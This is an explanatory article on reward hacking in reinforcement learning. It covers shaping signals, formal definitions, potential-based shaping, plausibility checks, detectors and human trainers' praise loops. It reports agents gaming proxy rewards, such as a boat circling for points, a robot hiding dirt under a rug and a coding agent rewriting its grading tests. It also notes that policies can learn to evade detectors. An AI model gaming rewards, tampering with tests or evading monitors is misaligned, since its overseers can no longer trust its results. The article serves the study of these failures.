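# Reward hacking through shaping signals: detection, plausibility checks and the limits of human override

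## Shaping signals, proxies and reward hacking

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent finds a way to raise its reward that fails to achieve, or actively harms, what its designers wanted. A well-known case comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal racing benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit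 them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The score in CoastRunners is a proxy reward, meaning a measurable reward that stands in for the intended objective, which here is winning the race. Designers introduce many proxies as shaping signals, which are auxiliary rewards added to the main reward to guide learning. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article on such cases, treats the boat's targets as a shaping reward. This fairly describes their role in the game, although OpenAI did not add them and trained the boat on the game's existing score.

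### Policies, rewards and returns

An agent acts in steps. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is just a number and very often zero. The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions; in general it gives a probability to each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one race, say), with later rewards multiplied by powers of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

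G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all the ways an episode might go. A rollout is one sampled attempt at the task.

A toy race with invented numbers shows how these quantities interact. The finish line is 20 steps away and gives 10 points, after which the episode ends, and γ is 0.95. A boat that drives straight there has a return of 10 × 0.95²⁰, or about 3.6. Suppose the designers place a 1-point target three steps from the start to draw the boat in the right direction, and the target reappears every three steps. A boat that hits it once and then finishes gets about 4.4. A boat that circles it for ever gets 0.95³ + 0.95⁶ + 0.95⁹ + …, or about 6.0, so the policy with the highest return never finishes the race. Raising γ to 0.99 gives more weight to the distant future and widens the gap, with a return of about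 9.1 for hitting the target once and finishing, and about 32.7 for circling.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the same terms to large language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model. The model typically receives one reward, at the end of the response, and developers commonly set γ to 1 because every response has a finite length.

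Designers add shaping signals because a reward that comes only at the end may be too rare to learn from. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and if it never reaches the goal, it receives nothing that distinguishes good actions from bad. The problem is acute for long chains of reasoning because, as Yang and colleagues note, the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain. So designers train on R + F, where R is the main reward and F rewards something they believe leads towards it. For language models, F might reward a suitable length, a required format, a readable style or progress through the steps of a solution. In a well-designed scheme, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main reward remains the criterion for evaluating the result. But training optimizes the sum, and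 a policy can raise the sum through F alone.

The effect of F depends heavily on whether its bonus recurs. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) contrasts a one-time bonus for a milestone with a bonus that recurs at every step. The recurring bonus is more dangerous in tasks that end, because it can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. In the toy race, if the target gave its bonus only once, the circling boat would score about 0.9, against 4.4 for the finisher. But even a one-time bonus can change which of two routes scores higher. Only special forms of F, notably potential-based shaping, are proven to leave the best policy unchanged.

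Yang and colleagues write that each additional shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. Rewards given only for the final outcome are harder to hack because they offer fewer such opportunities, but a model can still earn the full reward by reaching the right answer for the wrong reasons.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking is hard to define, even though examples are easy to recognise. Laidlaw's short research talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, opens with the burning boat from CoastRunners and the remark that people more or less know reward hacking when they see it. Formal definitions compare the proxy reward P, on which the agent trains, with the true reward R, an idealised function that would measure the intended objective exactly but that designers usually cannot write down. Let J(π, P) and J(π, R) be the expected returns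 of policy π under P and R respectively.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call P and R hackable if there are two policies π and π′ in the set under consideration such that

J(π′, P) > J(π, P) and J(π′, R) < J(π, R).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable, so raising it never lowers the true reward.

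Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room has a true reward of 1 point. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but earns less true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores strictly higher than another on the proxy and strictly lower on the true reward.

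That reassuring result depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. If the robot can clean a room with some probability in between, the same proxy fails. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, while the true reward ranks the second higher.

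Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. Over the set of all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), a pair of reward functions can be unhackable only in two trivial cases, when one function gives every policy the same return or when both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case, but the theorem allows both.

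The reason is that expected return is the sum, over every state and action, of the reward for that pair multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit it. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function is a straight slope over that space. Unless two slopes point the same way, some direction leads up one and down the other, and a policy with adjustable probabilities can take a small step in that direction. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because both sets still leave room to move in every direction.

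Skalse and colleagues show that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists when the list of policies is finite, because there are gaps between the points. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction, requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line, and re-derives the impossibility result by a more general route. The finite result offers limited reassurance in practice, because training can adjust a neural-network policy's probabilities by small amounts.

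Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically, so a pair counts as hackable even if the two disagree only about some elaborate behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true one, which training would hardly ever find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise argues that knowing a pair is hackable does not reveal whether the trained policy will do good or harm. As evidence of what happens in training, Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Pan and others, in which optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers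 should validate any policy trained on one before deploying it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different complaint: if nearly every proxy is hackable, the word does not separate reasonable proxies from absurd ones. An agent trained on the exact negative of the true reward would do terribly, yet nobody would call this hacking, because the negative was never a plausible stand-in. At the other end, a policy with mediocre results has not necessarily hacked anything. Their definition handles both problems with a reference policy π₀, which represents the behaviour that the designers had in mind, or had data on, when they made the proxy. It has two conditions:

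- Over the states and actions that π₀ visits, P and R have a correlation greater than zero.
- A policy π optimised for P ends up with J(π, R) < J(π₀, R).

So the proxy looks sensible in ordinary behaviour, and optimising it does worse than leaving the ordinary behaviour alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran one of their tests in a traffic simulator, where a few autonomous cars help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under a standard model of human driving, the two are correlated. When the researchers trained the autonomous cars on average speed alone, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the reference policy to about −57,400. The same pattern appeared in the other four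 environments, including a simulator of diabetes patients whose proxy prioritised cutting the cost of insulin. In another of the four, which trained a language model on a learned score, a larger reward model served as the true reward, so that result is weaker evidence about human judgement than the traffic result is about commuting.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, which seems an advantage in practice. A proxy can disagree with the true reward about many policies and still be acceptable, as long as optimising it does not produce a policy that does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. The definition's weakness is that it depends on the choice of reference policy. If that policy is poor, a trained policy can game the proxy flagrantly and still do no worse. The definition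 also suggests mitigating reward hacking by penalising the trained policy for straying from the reference.

CoastRunners fits both accounts. Among human players, who serve here as the reference policy, high scores and completed races plausibly go together, since a player has to travel the route to reach the targets along it. In the lagoon, however, a boat can score highly without finishing the race.

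### How a shaping signal fails

In the simplest kind of failure, designers write a bonus for the wrong thing. The boat's targets are one example. Krakovna and colleagues describe another, in which a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In such cases, the agent satisfies the rule as written. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards like these from loosely constrained environments, in which the reward may be reasonable but a bug lets the agent skip the challenge. Designers need to rewrite the reward in the first case and change the environment in the second. The boundary is fuzzy because rewards and constraints together specify the task.

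A learned score can fail even when its developers set out to measure the right thing. Developers train a reward model, which is a network, on human judgements or outcomes so that it can score new behaviour, and its scores are reliable mainly on inputs like those it was trained on. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a high score tends to mean real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial traits dominate the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a language model that writes long explanations because the reward model associates length with quality. The result can be over-optimisation, in which performance on the intended objective first improves with training and then gets worse. Human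 feedback on the new outputs can correct the score, at least for the outputs that people judge.

Finally, the agent can influence the source of the signal, whether that is a sensor, a record or what a human rater believes. This is called reward tampering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every reward exists physically, whether as a program on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, so an agent acting in the real world may be able to alter it. Their hypothetical example is a navigation system that scores well by nudging its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Wang and colleagues list more direct forms, such as a coding agent that rewrites the tests meant to grade its work.

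These failures can overlap. In an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues recount, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that human evaluators thought it was grasping the object. The learned score was wrong because the hand's position had misled the people who supplied the judgements. Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking and think the line between the two is somewhat imprecise. The distinction still matters for detection, because more judgements from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake, and only evidence from elsewhere could have exposed it.

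### Plausibility checks, detectors and human override

A plausibility check tests whether a reported reward fits other evidence about what happened. It acts on the reward itself, ideally after the agent has received it and before training uses it to update the policy. In CoastRunners, the obvious check would compare the score with the number of completed laps, since a record score with no laps is unlikely to reflect good racing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward, which makes such comparisons possible. How well the check works depends on how independent its evidence is. If the boat could trigger the lap counter from inside the lagoon, comparing laps with the score would reveal nothing.

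A detector is a procedure that flags outputs or whole training runs in which the agent is gaming the proxy. It examines behaviour and can work without a second measurement of success. *RH-Detect* (2026), for instance, tests how well language models can spot reward hacking in transcripts of another model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues sort detectors by whether they operate during training, while a model is in use, or afterwards on a frozen copy. The timing affects how reliable a detector is. If developers feed its verdict back into the reward during training, the detector becomes part of the proxy, and the policy can learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the hack. A detector used only to monitor a model in use does not create this incentive, but by then the training that produced the behaviour is over.

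Human override is a person's power to block an action, correct a reward, stop training or withdraw a model. Blocking happens before an action takes effect, and correcting a reward happens after the action but before the update that would reinforce it. Stopping training prevents further updates but leaves the earlier ones in the policy. Withdrawal comes after release, when the model may already have affected users. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback on the boat's episodes might have kept it from going around in circles, but reported no experiment testing this. The suggestion also assumes that someone was monitoring the boat's behavior as well as its score.

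## A bicycle rewarded for approaching its goal, and the shaping rule that followed

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They added a shaping signal that rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in small circles and never reached the goal. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, note that it could collect unlimited reward this way.

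Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a loop takes ten steps. Five bring the bicycle nearer to the goal and earn +1 each, and the other five take it farther away and earn nothing. Each lap earns 5 points, and the bicycle can keep circling indefinitely. If the goal is 20 steps away and worth 10 points, riding straight there earns 20 + 10 = 30 points, and then the episode ends. Circling passes that total during the seventh lap. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth about 51 points, against about 26.5 for the direct ride.

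Forbes and colleagues also describe a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. Human trainers have created similar cycles with praise.

An obvious fix for the bicycle is to subtract 1 point for every step away from the goal, so that each lap adds up to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this fix into a general rule in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

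### Why the shaping rewards cancel

The rule starts from a potential function Φ, which gives every state a score. The designers can choose any scores they like, though they would normally give higher ones to states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of n steps that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted shaping rewards add up as follows:

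[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters it and once with a minus sign when the agent leaves, so only the two ends survive. In a task that never ends, the first of these terms shrinks to nothing, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that does end, designers can remove it by setting the potential of the final state to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀) for every policy:

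J(π, R + F) = J(π, R) − Φ(s₀).

If the starting state varies, the last term is an average over starting states. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping subtracts the same number from the return of every policy and does not change their ranking. The same argument applies in the middle of an episode. In any state s, shaping lowers the value of every available action by Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

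This derivation does not require Φ to be sensible. A potential that favours states far from the goal would send an untrained agent the wrong way at first, but it could not make the wrong way optimal. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of the return that each action will bring. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner whose estimates start from Φ makes the same updates as one that starts without Φ and receives the shaping rewards. A bad potential is therefore like a bad first guess, which experience can correct, although this may take a long time.

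A good potential can greatly speed up learning. Ng and colleagues suggest using the best return achievable from each state, when the designers know it. The best action in every state then has a shaped value of zero and every other action has a negative value, so the agent can recognise a mistake without waiting for the episode to end. Designers who knew these values would have little need to train an agent, so in practice they use rough estimates such as distance to the goal.

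For the bicycle, let Φ be the negative of the distance to the goal and let γ = 1. The shaping reward is then the distance before the step minus the distance after it. A lap earns +1 five times and −1 five times, for a total of zero. The direct ride earns 20 from shaping and 10 from the goal, and a bicycle that circles a hundred times before riding to the goal earns the same total.

A bicycle may still be circling when a time limit ends the episode. Because the final state has zero potential, the last step gives the bicycle a shaping reward equal to its remaining distance, which brings its shaping total to 20 as well. This last reward keeps the shaping neutral, so the bicycle that reached the goal still scores 10 points more than the one that didn't.

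With γ = 0.99, a lap at distances between 15 and 20 earns about 1.75 points from shaping before discounting across steps. Over an endless ride, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 20, the same total as for the direct ride.

### Conditions on the potential

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. If designers know nothing more about the environment, potential differences are the only additive shaping rewards guaranteed to be safe, because any other kind will change the best policy in some environment. Still, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every non-trivial environment has some harmless bonuses that cannot take the potential form. Designers must already know a good deal about the environment to be sure that a particular bonus is one of them.

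The requirement that the potential be zero at the end of an episode is easy to overlook. Ng and colleagues considered tasks that either run forever or end in a single fixed state. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with extending the method to episodes that can end in different states or at different times. If the final potential is not zero, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to end. Suppose that, with γ = 1, the goal is worth 10 points and has zero potential, while a crash site has a potential of 15 because it lies in a promising area. The agent then scores 5 points more by crashing than by reaching the goal. Setting both potentials to zero removes the incentive to crash.

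Potentials may also change during training, as learned ones do. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the cancellation still works if designers fix each state's potential when the agent arrives and subtract that same value when it leaves.

The guarantee is harder to keep when the advice is not given as a potential. A person may naturally say "reward moves to the right" without knowing what score to give each state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that would accept any such advice. It learns a potential Φ(s, a), which scores actions as well as states, so that the difference γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) comes to match the advice. The agent then receives this difference as its shaping reward.

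Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a flaw in the proof. When the sum cancels, it leaves −Φ(s, a), which now depends on the action. To undo its effect, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that this was unnecessary if Φ started at zero. But Φ is learned during training and does not stay at zero, so later choices can go wrong. In hindsight, the claim looks implausible, because if the method passes on advice more or less as given, it will also pass on bad advice, including the bicycle's one-sided bonus.

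The original experiments had not exposed the flaw because they used only helpful advice. In one of them, an agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left to the bottom right, and the advice favoured moving right or down. Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the finding that this advice sped up learning, then showed that other advice could make the agent settle on a worse policy. They also derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but good advice no longer sped up learning once the correction was applied.

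Their much simpler alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping, gives the advice full weight at the start of training and fades it to zero, so the agent finishes by learning from the main reward alone. Damage from bad advice is then temporary if enough training remains after the fade for the agent to recover.

Exploration bonuses, which often reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar or unpredictable situations, raise a similar difficulty. In one experiment that Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe, an agent with such a bonus got stuck watching a screen of flashing random images. These bonuses depend on the agent's whole training history, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. The simplest version of the researchers' remedy lets the agent collect the bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all, suitably discounted, at the last step. It worked in small grid worlds. In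 Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards and long episodes, Forbes, Wang and colleagues found that neither this method nor the fading of advice outperformed an agent trained with the unmodified bonus. They propose a less restrictive method that changes a bonus only where it would alter which action is best. This method outperformed the unmodified bonus, but it relies on the agent's own estimates of future reward to decide where to make changes.

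### Bonuses without the guarantee

Designers still use bonuses that are not potential differences, and language models now write some of them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, which first appeared in May 2026, describes a case similar to the bicycle. In DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One model-written reward gave the agent 0.02 points for every forward step, so fifty steps in any direction earned a full point. The agent walked in circles and completed the task about 5 percent of the time.

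This was one of the worst rewards in the study. In the main experiments, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward code. The results below are average success rates over ten training runs. "Revised" means the model received the results of short trial runs, along with warnings about common mistakes, and could rewrite its reward up to three times.

| Task | No shaping | Model-written, one attempt | Model-written, revised | Hand-written |
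|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped greatly in the first two tasks, where an unaided agent rarely reached the goal. In FourRooms, every kind of shaping did worse than none, and the hand-written bonus did worst. A lower success rate does not prove that an agent was gaming its bonus, because a poorly designed bonus can also distract it. The benefit of revision is also uncertain. The researchers repeated the comparison between the one-attempt and revised versions with three language models, giving both versions the same initial guidance, and none of the six differences remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

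The revision process included an automatic plausibility check that raised a warning when the average reward exceeded 0.5 while the agent succeeded in fewer than 20 percent of episodes. An agent walking in circles can produce this combination, but so can one that has legitimately learned to fetch the key and has not yet found the goal. In a small test on KeyCorridor with three runs per version, removing the check raised success from 71 to 100 percent. The researchers suspect that false alarms had led the language model to rewrite rewards that were working.

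Language models can also be the agents that receive the bonus. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, first released in March 2026, Normann, Happe and colleagues trained a small model on a computer-security task with a main reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. Some versions added a bonus for finishing in few rounds, where a round is one call to the model plus the commands it issues. Only successful attempts earned the bonus, and it could not exceed 1 point, so every success scored higher than every failure.

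That precaution is weaker than it looks because training increases average total reward. Suppose the limit is 20 rounds and the bonus equals the fraction of rounds left unused. A careful policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time, always in round 16, averages 0.8 from the main reward and 0.18 from the bonus. A hasty policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time, always in round 4, averages 0.6 from the main reward and 0.64 from the bonus. The hasty policy earns a higher average total, 1.24 compared with 0.98, even though it fails twice as often.

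In the actual experiment, the bonus made the agent faster. At the best checkpoint of each version, the agent succeeded within five rounds in 80 percent of test runs with the bonus and 50 percent without it. But after 1,000 training steps, it succeeded within 20 rounds on held-out tasks 75 percent of the time with the bonus and 83 percent without it. The gap was the same in a second pair of versions that also rewarded low running time, at 79 percent with the bonus and 87 percent without it.

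Each of these figures comes from 100 test runs, so an 8-point gap could be chance, though that is less likely because it appears in both pairs. All four versions also got worse on the held-out tasks late in training while still succeeding on the training tasks, which suggests overfitting. Normann and colleagues say that gaming the round count is a plausible reason for the extra loss. Agents with the bonus often tried familiar tricks in the first round, before seeing any evidence that they would work, a habit that helps only in familiar environments. Potential-based shaping would not necessarily have prevented the overfitting, because the theorem covers the best policy in the training environment, not how well a policy transfers to another.

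### Potentials from vision-language models

Writing a useful potential for a robot arm is hard, which is one reason designers fall back on ad hoc bonuses. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) derive the potential from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model receives two images of the robot's surroundings and a short description of the goal, and picks the image that shows more progress. A second network learns from many such choices to give each image a score. Müller and Kudenko map the score to the range from 0 to 0.9, set it to zero in terminal states and use it as Φ. The upper limit keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so the step into the goal still brings a positive reward. The theorem doesn't require this, but it makes the goal easier to learn from.

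The vision-language models were small and their judgements were often poor. Their accuracy across seven simulated tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, ranged from 48 to 75 percent. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5 percent. One of the two models chose the second image at least 80 percent of the time, regardless of what the images showed. Agents with the learned potential still generally learned faster than agents with only the goal reward, though the gains were slight where the model's choices were no better than chance.

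Müller and Kudenko also compared their method with one that adds the learned score directly to the goal reward. The methods did about equally well on two tasks, but on three others, adding the score directly interfered with learning and could lead to worse policies. This is the most useful comparison in the paper, because both methods use the same kind of flawed judgement and differ mainly in how they turn it into reward. Most of these results average only five training runs.

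In a harsher test, they replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and ran each setting 20 times on a door-opening task. When every answer was wrong, the potential pushed the agent away from the goal. The agent learned more slowly at first, but it still learned the task and eventually did better than an agent without shaping, perhaps because the wrong answers made it explore more. That advantage may well be specific to this task. Differences of a learned score are also used to train reasoning models, where the scores apply to steps of an argument.

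### When the main reward is wrong

In all of these robot tasks, the simulator's state showed whether the door was open. The theorem is useful only when the main reward is this accurate, because it guarantees only that J(π, R + F) ranks policies in the same order as J(π, R). If R is a poor proxy, shaping preserves the proxy's ranking, including the high rank of policies that game it. For example, adding a potential-based term to the CoastRunners score would not have changed the ranking of the policy that circled in the lagoon.

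Osei (2026) gives a small demonstration in the October preprint *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, including covered ones. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Osei added potential-based shaping to help the robot find its way, with the potential Φ equal to minus the distance to the next piece of dirt or to the bin.

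After 500 training episodes, the robot's final policy reached a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. It had covered two cells and delivered nothing. The 23, out of a maximum of 24, is only slightly above the starting point, since 20 cells look clean before the robot moves. The shaping worked as the theorem guarantees and guided the robot efficiently to the dirt. But the sensor gave the same score for laying a rug as for making a delivery, and laying a rug takes only one action.

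Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt, and mixed 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning into its training. The new policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four units, again with a proxy reward of 23. The penalty was probably not enough by itself. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its cleaning slipped back towards the first robot's. Both robots trained on a single fixed layout, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often either result would recur. The penalty also required Osei to know in advance which two tricks to forbid.

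## Trainers whose praise taught agents to go in circles

The bicycle's designers had written their bonus as a rule, so they could have checked it for loops before training. A person who praises or scolds an agent as it acts also supplies a shaping signal, but one with no formula to inspect. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether such feedback contains similar loops.

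In one experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the top-right corner, and the other four tiles were garden. The dogs had to learn to reach the house by the path. Each person watched all 24 possible moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each move on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to treats (+1).

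One possible loop takes the dog three steps along the path, two through the garden and one back to the start. A trainer who praises the three path steps and the step out of the garden, but scolds the two garden steps, gives 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1 point per lap. The participants' feedback for this loop averaged +1.20, and 36 of the 39 gave it a positive total.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), reanalysed these data and added new experiments. They asked whether the trainers thought the loops would appeal to a dog. Of the 39 trainers, 35 had said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback. In a stricter count, the researchers used such answers to judge the loops through the garden, and again found at least one rewarding loop in the feedback of 36 trainers. A repeat with 80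 new participants gave similar results for physical (36 of 40) and verbal (35 of 40) feedback.

The researchers conclude that people use praise to tell the learner that an action is correct, without thinking of it as something the learner will try to collect. This explanation fits about 15 of the 39 trainers well. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, which neither theory predicted. Their feedback creates an even simpler loop, because a dog can keep earning praise by walking back and forth along the path.

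Trainers reduce their praise slowly as a dog improves. In another experiment, 37 people trained one dog whose improvement the researchers had scripted. After two perfect days, the dog walked the six-step loop, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a positive total. In a longer version with 41 people and seven perfect days, the average total for the loop was +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. These trainers were still rewarding individual correct steps, so other loops may still have earned a positive total.

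### Training agents that respond

The dogs in those experiments did not learn from the feedback. Ho and colleagues then ran three experiments, each with 180 people, in which a learning algorithm controlled the dog or, in one experiment, a child. Some algorithms were standard reinforcement learners designed to maximise total feedback. Others treated each piece of feedback as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted. Training lasted ten simulated days of up to ten steps each.

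Both kinds of algorithm learned to stay on the path. The ones that treated feedback as evidence also learned to enter the house, while the reward maximisers often kept walking to collect more praise. Every algorithm, including the reward maximisers, learned the whole task when simulated trainers gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished steps in the garden and steps backward.

In all three experiments, people had less success training reward maximisers that could plan using a map of the grid than those that learned by trial and error. The planners were better at finding loops that earned a net reward. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable learner will compensate for imprecise feedback.

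The trainers could have broken the loops by praising less or punishing more. But the researchers found no evidence that trainers reduced their praise for intermediate steps more when the learner was exploiting it. In the first of these experiments, trainers even praised the planners slightly more. They could watch the agent and correct its reward at every step, but this helped little, presumably because they did not realise their own praise was causing the loops. The experiments were short and used online participants, so more experienced trainers might do better.

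### Positive circuits and TAMER

Knox and Stone had already met this problem while building agents for people to train. They call it the "positive circuits" problem in their 2012 paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. As with the bicycle, the agent makes a net gain in reward on each lap but stops receiving reward once it reaches the goal.

People tend to praise more than they punish, which makes such circuits likely. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines per game gave more praise than punishment.

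A four-state version of the dog's task shows how the discount factor γ affects the outcome. The dog goes from the start to a corner, where it can enter the house or turn into the garden, and the garden leads back to the start. The trainer gives +1 for walking to the corner, +2 for entering the house, −1 for entering the garden and +1 for leaving it. A lap therefore earns 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 point. A dog at the corner that turns into the garden and circles forever has a return of

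(−1 + γ + γ²) / (1 − γ³).

The numerator is the value of one lap starting from the corner, and the denominator accounts for all the later laps.

| Discount factor | Value of entering the house | Value of circling through the garden |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 2 | 32.7 |
| γ = 0 | 2 | −1 |

With γ = 0.99, the dog circles, and the trainer would have to raise the reward for entering the house from 2 to about 33 to stop it. With γ = 1, no finite reward would be enough. With γ = 0, the dog compares only the immediate responses, +2 and −1, and enters the house. Circling stops being worthwhile here once γ falls below about 0.88, but that threshold depends on the rewards the trainer gives, which designers do not know in advance.

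TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, sets the discount factor γ to zero. It trains a model to predict the trainer's reward for each action in each state, and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted reward. This approach assumes that the trainer already considers future consequences when judging the present action, so adding later rewards would count those consequences twice.

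To test this choice, Knox and Stone took reward models from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents to drive a simulated car up a hill, and trained new agents on these models with different discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. Yet all 19 agents collected more predicted human reward per episode with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. Many drove well at first, then got worse as they discovered the circuits and over-optimised the trainers' approval.

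But the original trainers had been teaching agents with γ = 0, and might have responded differently to far-sighted ones. So the researchers ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained agents in a maze in real time, with discount factors from 0 to 1. Success again fell as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), even though those groups had only ten and seven trainers. Of the 42 final reward models, 35 contained a positive circuit.

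Trainers in the groups with higher discount factors tended to give less praise relative to punishment. One reported that only the punishment key seemed to have any effect. This suggests that some people adapt, unlike those who trained the virtual dogs, but not enough to make far-sighted agents as easy to train as short-sighted ones.

### What the remedies give up

An agent with γ = 0 needs guidance in every state. If a trainer rewards only entry into the house, the agent has no reason to prefer any action until it is at the door. A far-sighted agent can work backwards from that single reward to find a better route than the trainer knows, or a detour when the usual route is blocked. Knox and Stone explain that a short-sighted agent can learn a policy from human reward but not the goal behind it.

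A less drastic remedy is to restart the agent after it reaches the goal and count the rewards that follow, so that finishing no longer ends the praise. A later study listed in *Peter Stone's Selected Publications* found that this reduced the problem in simple tasks and sometimes removed it. In the four-state example, if the restart is immediate, the direct route earns 3 points every two steps, while circling earns 1 point every three. The remedy works only if the trainer's rewards make the direct route earn more per step than circling.

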